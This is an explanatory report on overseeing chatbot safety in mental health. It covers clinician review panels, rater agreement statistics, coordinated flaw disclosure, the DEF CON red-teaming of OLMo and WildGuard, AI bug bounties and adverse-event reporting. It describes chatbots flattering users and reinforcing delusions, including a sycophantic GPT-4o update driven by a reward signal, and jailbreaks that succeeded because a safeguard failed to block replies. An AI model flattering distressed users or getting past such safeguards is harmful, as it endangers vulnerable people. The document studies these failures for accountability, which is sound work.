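| Area | OpenAI's estimate from live use, against August's GPT-5 | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% fewer undesired replies | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer undesired replies (677 rated) |
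| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 rated) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 rated) |

OpenAI estimates that failures fell by 65% to 80%. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller fall of 39% to 52%. This is surprising because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which by most accounts was worse than the August version of GPT-5 that OpenAI used as its baseline. The difference may arise because the clinicians rated hard cases, while OpenAI's estimate came from ordinary traffic. OpenAI also gives no starting rate for live use, so nobody outside the company can work out how many conversations a 65% fall represents.

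Outside experts also thought the model had improved. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave more specific advice, but she said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation such as Hanna's.

OpenAI has since worked on this problem with members of the network. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when ChatGPT should make a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover and how long the model should take it into account, and their advice shaped the product. But the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and Hanna showed no sign of any of these.

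The company also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. It meets regularly to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. Individual members advised on which parental controls to build first and on the wording of alerts to parents. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company itself makes the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

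The council's limits showed on the day OpenAI introduced it. Hours later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, a plan that had not been shared with his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council later opposed the plan unanimously. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way in, but OpenAI kept working on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming. The council may have influenced the delay, but no public evidence shows that it did.

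Anthropic also takes clinical advice but keeps the final decision. It announced in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that it was working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which brings together clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts to advise on how Claude should respond. Meta has given outside experts more power over its social media. Its Oversight Board chooses its own cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta must also reply publicly to the board's wider recommendations, although it may reject them. No chatbot developer is known to have given clinicians similar power over a model.

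### What 77% agreement means

OpenAI reports that its experts reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of the replies they rated. Some of that agreement would happen by chance.

If two raters each fail 200 of the same 1,000 replies at random, without reading them, they will both fail about 40 (20% of 20%) and both pass about 640 (80% of 80%). They will agree on about 680 replies, or 68%, even though their ratings contain no information about the replies.

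Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. For 77% agreement in this example:

κ = (0.77 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.28

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 71% agreement, kappa would be 0.09. OpenAI's actual kappa may be higher. If each rater had marked half the replies as failures, chance agreement would be 50%, and 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.54. OpenAI calls the reliability of its raters "fair", which on one common scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. It does not publish the failure rates needed to calculate kappa.

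In the same example, two raters who each fail 200 replies and agree on 770 must have failed the same 85, and at least one of them failed 315. With agreement this low, a company that acts on any objection would investigate nearly four times as many replies as one that acts only on unanimous verdicts. NOHARM's requirement of a unanimous verdict suits a ranking of chatbots, but when a company is deciding whether to hold a launch, one psychiatrist's alarm about a suicide reply seems like enough reason for a second look.

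In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether 100 simulated counselling dialogues were harmful, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of an AI judge. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, which the paper describes as strong, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item belongs in one category, because a few disagreements then lower it sharply. It is best to publish both figures, along with the share of items that each rater marked as failures.

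Psychiatrists can disagree about chatbot replies even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies on eight scales, after a 90-minute session in which the three practised and compared scores. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor reliability.

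The disagreement followed a pattern. On the scale for professional boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, explaining in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging the scores applies a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. Adding raters would not settle the question, because someone still has to choose the standard.

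Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement about suicide than about attention-deficit disorder, but the gap was only 0.137 points on a five-point scale. They had deliberately chosen three psychiatrists with different backgrounds, who judged each reply on its own, without the history a clinician would normally have.

Agreement is much higher in some other studies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which checked the VERA-MH test against human judgement, found a reliability of about 0.77 among clinicians who rated conversations about suicide risk. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on replies to people with psychosis, using criteria written with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, though the raters were not specialists themselves. The form of the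 question probably explains much of the difference. Raters agree more readily on whether a chatbot described a method of suicide than on whether it was warm enough. A rubric that leaves out questions like the second will produce high agreement but measure less.

A company that wants to launch can always find some disagreement among its clinicians, so it helps to set the rule for release, including how many objections will delay it, before seeing the ratings.

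### How medicine reviews its own failures

Medicine has several ways of making specialists review failures. The oldest in common use is the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular closed meeting where a hospital department discusses patients who died or suffered complications. A doctor involved in the case recounts the events in order. Colleagues ask what the team knew at each point and what else it could have done. They then agree on lessons, and in a well-run conference someone takes charge of each change and reports back. Most US states limit the use of these discussions in lawsuits so that doctors can speak frankly.

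Doctors who review failures together aren't always frank about errors. For *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (2003), Pierluissi and colleagues sent trained observers to 332 case discussions at four US teaching hospitals. Errors that had harmed a patient came up in 42% of the surgical cases but only 18% of those in internal medicine, and discussion leaders seldom called an error an error. The study covers only what doctors discuss, and there is little evidence that the conferences make patients safer.

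Hospitals use root cause analysis for the most serious events. *RCA²* (2015), a guide from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, recommends a team of four to six people who had no part in the event. The team starts within 72 hours, interviews staff, builds a timeline and keeps asking why each step happened until it reaches causes that the hospital can change. It then proposes actions, which the guide ranks by strength, rating equipment redesign that makes a mistake impossible as strong and telling staff to be careful as weak. A senior manager approves or rejects each action and must explain any rejection to the team.

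OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is a little like one of these analyses, because it traces the launch to a reward signal, a missing test and a decision to trust the A/B results. By the hospital guide's standards, a sycophancy test that automatically blocks a launch would be a strong action, while a promise to value vibe checks more is a weak one because it depends on people remembering it when they are in a hurry.

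Hospitals often settle for weak actions too. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at one US academic hospital. Only 106 proposed any solution. Training was the most common, at 20% of all proposed solutions, and the same types of event kept happening. The study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, but it suggests that an analysis does little good if nobody has to make a real change.

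Clinical trials are the closest parallel to OpenAI's position before the launch, since both involve a new product, a group of people trying it and early results. Many large trials have a data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who do not work for the sponsor. Before the trial starts, the board and the sponsor agree on what the board will see, how often it will meet and what results would normally justify stopping. A separate statistician prepares interim results that show which group is getting the drug. The board discusses these in a closed session, and the sponsor and the treating doctors usually do not see them. The board then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision but rarely ignores a recommendation to stop on safety grounds, partly because it would have to justify doing so to regulators and ethics committees.

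The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this can matter. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in 1989 the trial's board saw that more patients were dying on two of the drugs than on placebo, and the trial stopped giving those two. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Doctors had relied on a measure that improved even though more patients were dying, much as OpenAI relied on thumbs-up ratings.

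One dramatic trial doesn't prove that boards make research safer in general, and nobody has randomly assigned trials to have a board or not. Early results can also mislead. Bassler and colleagues (2010) found that trials stopped early because a treatment seemed to work showed larger benefits, on average, than similar trials that ran to the end. Boards therefore usually require very strong evidence to stop a trial for benefit, but may accept weaker evidence to stop one for harm.

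A similar board could watch a chatbot's A/B tests, but it would also need to see the testers' notes and the results from simulated conversations and old chat logs, because the A/B data would contain few failures that affect small groups of users. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a week's test with 100,000 people would include only about 70 such users. Few of them would get a reply bad enough to be noticed.

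### The FDA's advisory committee

Governments also consult specialists. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Digital Health Advisory Committee held a public meeting on 6 November 2025 about mental-health devices that use generative AI. According to ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025), members saw promise in these tools but worried about how easily AI sways people, how to monitor suicidal thoughts, and the possible effects of long-term use. All three concerns also apply to ordinary chatbots.

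The meeting focused on a narrower group of products, devices that FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines as intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, or for similar purposes. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the committee would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. That left out ChatGPT and Hanna's homework app, although people in distress use general chatbots regardless of what the makers intended.

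The FDA picked the subject, and its officials gave the opening presentations. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025), the committee's general function is "to provide advice and recommendations". It can't approve a device or keep one off the market, but it is more open than a company's council. Anyone could watch the meeting or submit comments, and the agenda included a statement on conflicts of interest.

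### What turns advice into authority

These bodies differ less in their expertise than in what they are allowed to look at and what happens when they object.

| Body | Who sets the agenda | What it sees | If it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's in-house testers | OpenAI | The new model, before launch | Managers decide; OpenAI has promised to give the objection more weight |
| Global Physician Network | OpenAI | Prompts and replies that OpenAI supplies | OpenAI decides |
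| Expert Council | Mainly OpenAI | Plans and questions that OpenAI brings | OpenAI decides |
| Root cause analysis team | The hospital picks the event; the team follows the causes | Records, equipment and staff interviews | Under the 2015 guide, a manager must give reasons for rejecting an action |
| Trial monitoring board | A charter agreed before the trial | Interim results for each group | The sponsor decides, but seldom overrules a safety stop |
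| FDA advisory committee | The FDA | Presentations and public comments | The FDA decides |

Seeing the raw cases may matter most, because a council that hears only about planned features can't discover that long conversations are going wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, before the April launch, Altman and other leaders were getting emails from people who said ChatGPT had understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails on to a few deputies. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, but a psychiatrist who had read the emails alongside the testers' notes might well have recognised the danger.

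Since 2024, OpenAI's board of directors has had a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. Clinicians don't have that power. OpenAI's account of the April update does not mention the committee. The directors may never learn of a decline in a mental-health score unless a rule requires someone to report it to them.

There are good reasons not to give clinicians a simple veto. Jafari and colleagues found that clinicians disagree with one another, and a psychiatrist who is held responsible only for harm may block a model that would have helped many more people than it hurt. Delaying a release can also do harm if the new version is safer than the one in use. GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly worse than the October model but better than the August one, so whether a veto would have been right depends on which version people would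 otherwise have been using. Jackson would have governments, rather than companies, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because a company loses money by waiting while its rivals launch. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the government's assessors would still have to decide which psychiatrist to believe when psychiatrists disagree.

Requiring managers to answer specialists' concerns in writing would be much less burdensome than giving specialists a veto. In April 2025, it would have required a named manager to write down, before the launch, why the A/B results outweighed the testers' doubts and what result would change the decision.

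## How outside testers report flaws to developers

An outside tester who finds a flaw in a chatbot can't make the company reply. In software security, testers have dealt with this problem for about 30 years through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer first and publish after an agreed time or a fix. Chatbot companies have adopted the practice mainly for security bugs, so someone who finds that a chatbot reinforces users' delusions may struggle to get a report accepted.

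### How software companies handle reports

Suppose a tester discovers that changing one digit in a web address opens another customer's bank statement. She writes privately to the bank's security team and lists the steps. The team acknowledges the report, reproduces the bug and decides how urgent it is. Engineers then correct the code. The tester publishes once the fix is out or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. The deadline gives the bank time to protect its customers but stops it from keeping the flaw secret by doing nothing.

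If the bank denies that there is a bug, she can publish anyway or ask a coordinator to step in, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which also helps when several companies' products share a bug. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities and handles disputes about what belongs in it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the FDA includes the practice in its guidance on medical devices.

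Some findings about chatbots fit this process well. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published the finding 90 days later.

### Why chatbot flaws are different

A chatbot flaw is usually a rate of failure, unlike the bank's bug, which shows up every time. Cattell and colleagues compare it to a flaw in a spam filter. People expect a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email has little use, but a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once. Giving a suicidal person a method is surely one of these, and a company shouldn't wait for 200 trials before acting on it.

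Because the evidence is statistical, testers and developers can mislead each other. A tester might run a thousand chats and send only the ten worst. A developer might reject a sound report by claiming that failures are negligibly rare in its own data, which outsiders cannot check.

Fixes are also less certain. The bank corrects a few lines of code, but a chatbot developer may have to retrain the model, which can cause a different problem. A chatbot trained to challenge grand claims might stop encouraging Hanna but start discouraging students whose ideas are good. Flaws can return in a later version, so Cattell and colleagues want companies to keep the examples from each accepted report and retest them periodically.

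One flaw may affect several companies' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Testers therefore have to find and notify each affected company themselves. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed.

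The hardest difference to deal with is that people may disagree about whether the chatbot has done anything wrong. A bank that shows customers one another's statements has clearly made a mistake, but a tutoring company whose chatbot is warm and encouraging may well have asked for that. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design, so a tester can show a breach of that intent only if the company has written it down.

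### A proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues would start by extending the model card, a public document that describes a model and its limits, to cover the whole product, including any filters. The company would state what the product is for, with measurable targets where possible, and list the known problems that it can't or won't fix in the next year. Hanna's tutoring company might promise that its chatbot corrects mistaken physics even after a thousand messages, which a tester could check.

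The tester would submit sample prompts and replies and explain which statement in the card they contradict. The company would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour breaches the card. If the company rejected the report, the tester could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could ask for the company's own data and review it in confidence, so the company could not win a dispute just by claiming to have better data.

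The company writes the card, so it could promise very little. Cattell and colleagues try to address this weakness with a "common use" clause. Once a set share of users relied on a product for some purpose, flaws in that use would become reportable, whether or not the company had planned for it. Emotional support would probably qualify for the big general chatbots. But the proposal doesn't set the threshold, and someone with access to usage data would have to measure how many people use the product for each purpose.

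### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, organisers tried out much of this process at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, alongside WildGuard, a second model meant to stop harmful exchanges. The organisers had made unachievable claims in the model card so that participants would have plenty to disprove. Over two days, participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

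A valid report had to show a significant problem that contradicted the documentation, and its evidence had to support the claim. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. They checked each report quickly and gave a full review only to those that passed. They sent most back after the quick check, usually because a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. The software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide the attempts in which OLMo had behaved well.

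The judges had to change the payments during the first day. They introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples and reserved $500 for evidence of systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and collect $50 for each. By the end of the day, the judges paid for a jailbreak only if it demonstrated a general failure. One security engineer complained about the stricter rules but learned to meet them and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

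Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card could be read as supporting legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges changed the card to rule out legal use. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes harm by responsible users much less likely, but that seems optimistic because the model had not changed and few chatbot users read model cards. A new line in the documentation advising against long conversations would not have helped Hanna.

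The reports also exposed a mistake in the setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse but did not block its reply, so jailbreaks worked more often than they should have. Participants couldn't see how the safeguard was set up, and outside testers rarely can, so a company should not reject a report for getting the cause wrong.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The improvement they most wanted was a tool that would let participants label replies themselves, for example as safe or unsafe. They also recommend publishing accepted reports as examples for others. Some reports needed judges who knew law or chemistry, and the organisers suggest that a company without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

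The two-day OLMo exercise was a weaker test of independent judging because the model's own safety team ruled on participants' cases, although volunteers helped argue them. Most participants attacked the safety filters, as one would expect of hackers. The event was also too short to test how OLMo behaves in conversations that last for weeks, such as a six-week discussion of physics.

### Writing a model flaw report

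Suppose a university researcher hears about Hanna and tests the same homework app. She writes a script for an imaginary student who becomes convinced that she has discovered a law of nature, and runs it in 200 separate conversations. Her report, with invented details and numbers, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Tutoring app, version 4.2, tested 3–7 March; the app does not show which model it uses |
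| Access | Ordinary student accounts in Ireland, with memory of past chats switched off |
| Prompts | 150 scripted messages, attached in full; in the last, the student says she is leaving university to work on her discovery |
| Expected behaviour | The app's published description promises to correct mistakes, so the chatbot should say that the pattern is not evidence of a new law |
| Observed failure | The chatbot confirms the discovery and supports her decision to leave |
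| Trials | 200, with every conversation attached |
| Failures | 12, or 6% (95% interval: 3.5% to 10.2%) |
| Severity | High: a user could abandon her degree, and the replies could worsen a manic or psychotic episode |
| Who is affected | People in long conversations, especially those prone to mania or psychosis; perhaps users of other apps built on the same model |
| Disclosure | Sent to the tutoring company and the developer; publication planned after 90 days |

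The interval shows how much the result might vary by chance. The researcher can calculate it with Wilson's method, where p is the observed failure rate (0.06), n is the number of trials (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 0.035 and 0.102. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the app did not change during the test. The result applies only to this script, so it doesn't mean that the app misleads 6% of its students.

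The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If a retest produced six failures in 200, the rate would seem to have halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with no failures in 200, the true rate could still be almost 2%.

Real reporting forms often leave out some of these fields. The forms Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and the tester's location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. Three of the 12 systems surveyed accept anonymous reports.

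Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. They have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. It directs those reporters to the proper authorities.

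### What developers accept and pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that mentioned them always accepted reports of unauthorised access to data. Harmful or insecure output was accepted in 10 cases and excluded in 12, and jailbreaks were accepted in only 3 of 11. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned unsafe content.

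Three large developers pay outsiders for valid reports of some AI flaws through bug bounties. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open only to accepted applicants. Google has had a separate AI programme since October 2025, described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

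| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Hijacked or harmful AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks that work on a wide range of questions and reveal detailed information about biological threats | Security and abuse flaws in its AI products |
| Excludes | Jailbreaks; harmful content with no demonstrated impact | Narrow jailbreaks; ordinary security bugs, which go elsewhere | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and "alignment issues" |
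| Highest payment | $7,500 | $35,000 | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Publication | Under the 2024 security rules, only with OpenAI's permission, which it aimed to give within 90 days | Only with Anthropic's permission, even after a fix | After reasonable notice to Google |

The OpenAI figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which also reports that the safety programme follows the security programme's rules, with additions. Google's higher figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

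Companies are often vague about when they will reply. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies specified 90 days, while others promised an answer as soon as possible. OpenAI promised a "prompt" first response in its 2024 rules, and Anthropic gives no time on its programme page.

The report on Hanna's app would probably earn nothing from any of these programmes. OpenAI may make an exception for flaws that lead directly to user harm, but the tester must offer "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and a tendency to flatter people in long chats has no such simple fix. To earn the top payment, a tester must reproduce the flaw consistently. For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the flaw to recur in at least 50% of attempts, far above the researcher's 6%. The company pays much more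 for other findings, up to $100,000 for a security flaw and, in a private programme, $50,000 for a universal jailbreak involving biological risks.

OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour from its 2024 bug bounty because, according to the rules, they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form. That is a fair reason not to offer cash rewards, but a form only collects reports unless someone acknowledges them and agrees on a date for publication.

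Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. It is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, and so who reported it first. There may also be infinitely many of them. The first reason makes sense for someone who tricks a chatbot into being rude, but it doesn't work for Hanna, because the harm happened entirely within her own sessions.

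Brown and Jaycox add that staff sometimes can't reproduce a problem even with a clear video of it. Still, about one in six of the roughly 140 reports in the programme's first year led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties.

The companies differ most on secrecy. Google's slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", while Anthropic makes participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved flaws. Secrecy is easy to defend when a jailbreak reveals how to make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to defend when a chatbot harms distressed users, since their families and rival developers need to know.

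### Terms of service and safe harbour

To find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, a tester has to write as if she were planning it. The company's filters may flag her account, and its terms may forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a study halfway through and prevent the tester from checking whether a later fix works.

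Testers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research (CyberScoop), but a study of chatbot flattery may not count as security research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can adopt.

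A safe harbour is a company's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. For chatbot testers, it should also protect against account bans, which are more likely than lawsuits. A company can offer safe harbour without offering a bounty. OpenAI's 2024 rules, for example, extended it to research on model behaviour, which the company would not normally pay for. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest.

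HackerOne's safe harbour excludes research done for extortion, and OpenAI's rules required testers to use only their own accounts and to stop if they came across other people's data. A company also can't promise that prosecutors or other companies won't take legal action, so the researcher who tested Hanna's app would need a safe harbour from both the tutoring company and the developer. Employees who report problems at work need separate legal protection against retaliation.

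Developers have reasons to keep these promises narrow. Testing can compromise privacy, since a tester might collect real users' chats and the company may need personal data to reproduce a report. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can also claim to be a researcher, and a filter can't distinguish the two. A company can reduce the risk of misuse by having testers register in advance and report dangerous results promptly. That risk is much smaller in mental-health testing, because a tester who gets a chatbot to praise her physics theory learns nothing she could use to hurt anyone, so strict rules for biological research are a poor reason to restrict this work.

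The volume of reports is a more general problem. At DEF CON, a team of specialists had to review 200 reports in two days, and a large developer's public form could attract far more. AI makes reports quick to write, and some companies now require testers to disclose whether they used it. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering reports by the sender's record, as the bounty platform Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. That would save time reviewing jailbreaks from strangers, but it would work badly for people with no record, such as a psychiatrist reporting her first chatbot failure or Hanna's brother, who has four screenshots and cannot run 200 trials.

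## Reports of harm from users, families and clinicians: the medical model

Hanna's brother can't test her chatbot, but he can report what happened to her. Clinical trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so drug regulators keep collecting reports like his after a drug is on sale and search them for patterns. Chatbots have no equivalent system yet, although a support group, several research teams and OpenAI have each gathered some of the evidence it would use.

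### Who reports, and what they report

In the United States, patients and doctors can report a suspected side effect to the FDA's MedWatch programme, or to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) if it followed a vaccination. These reports are mostly voluntary. But a manufacturer that receives one must pass it on, and healthcare facilities must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, according to the FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting*.

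The rules for vaccines are stricter. Anyone can report to VAERS, and manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, healthcare providers must report any event on an official list that occurs within a set time after vaccination, and any event that the manufacturer lists as a reason not to give another dose.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which is also open to anyone. MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* says that people can report a suspected link without proving it. For established medicines, it asks for all serious suspected reactions. For new medicines under extra monitoring, which carry a black triangle on their leaflets, it asks for every suspected reaction, however mild. The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates British doctors, and GMC's *Good practice in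 proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* makes both kinds of report a professional duty.

A VAERS report is short enough for a relative to complete, and most of its fields would also work in a report about a chatbot. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| What VAERS asks for | Equivalent for Hanna |
|---|---|
| Age, date of birth and sex | First-year student, 19, female |
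| Vaccine brand and dosage | Name of the tutoring app, the model behind it if known, and hours of use a day |
| Date, time and place of vaccination | Dates of first and heaviest use |
| When the event began | Belief in a new law of nature from about week four; little sleep from week five |
| Symptoms and outcome | Fixed belief, lost sleep, missed lectures; not yet recovered |
| Medical tests | Psychiatric assessment, if she has had one |
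| Doctor's contact details | University health service |

The brand and dosage field would be the hardest to complete, because a chatbot may change from one week to the next under the same brand name, whereas a vaccine does not. Follow-up would also be harder. When a report is serious, VAERS staff request the patient's medical records directly from the hospital, but for a chatbot they would need the company's chat log.

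Staff translate each report into standard terms, so that "couldn't sleep" and "insomnia" count as the same thing. The FDA uses an international medical dictionary for drug reports. There is no agreed dictionary for chatbot harms, so "spiralling", "AI psychosis" and "obsessed with the bot" might all describe the same illness or three different ones.

The FDA gets about 6 million adverse-event reports a year, according to *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* (2026) by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In March 2026 the agency began moving them into a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. CIDRAP notes that the FDA has not explained how it will check the credibility of reports at that speed. The rules for submitting reports did not change with the launch,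 according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

### What follows a signal

Regulators look for signals, which MHRA's *Guidance on adverse drug reactions* defines as information that a drug may cause a reaction nobody had properly documented before. A signal usually requires more than one report, and it is not a confirmed side effect.

Every week the MHRA's software scores each combination of drug and reaction by how much more often than expected it appears in the database. Scientists, physicians and pharmacists then assess the combinations that meet set criteria. For established medicines, they also pick out cases such as deaths and reactions in children. They assess every report on a black-triangle medicine, whatever its score, because a single report might matter when so little is known about the drug. A similar rule would suit newly released chatbot models, whose effects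 on vulnerable users are just as uncertain.

Assessors next look for other evidence, including epidemiological studies and data from the manufacturer and foreign regulators, and weigh the risk against the drug's benefits. If they conclude that the drug causes the reaction, the MHRA may add a warning, restrict who can take the drug or, rarely, remove it from the market. The FDA has similar options. It also publishes a quarterly list of potential signals that it is still evaluating, and FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that listing a drug does not mean it has the risk.

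Very few reports are sometimes enough to change a product's label. The FDA received four reports of a serious bone-marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic Zyvox in 2000, and revised the label. A single report of paralysis after rib surgery led to a label change for a product that stops bleeding, because it could swell and press on the spinal cord. These reports were convincing because the events were rare and followed soon after treatment. The FDA is more cautious about reports of strokes and heart attacks, which have many other causes. Delusions and suicidal thoughts also have many other causes, so four reports of them in chatbot users would be much weaker evidence.

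### Most harm goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects people reported with those that had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported no more reliably, with a median of 95% unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, the national reporting programme received reports of 4%.

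Under-reporting is harder to correct for because it changes with publicity. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2026) covers a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In the Valencia region of Spain, only 27.54% of cases after Covid vaccination were reported to the regional reporting centre. The share differed widely between types of vaccine, perhaps because doctors were paying closer attention to the type already known for rare blood clots. Another study cited in the paper found that 12% to 64% of cases were reported, depending on the vaccine. One vaccine could therefore have five times as many reports as another without being more dangerous.

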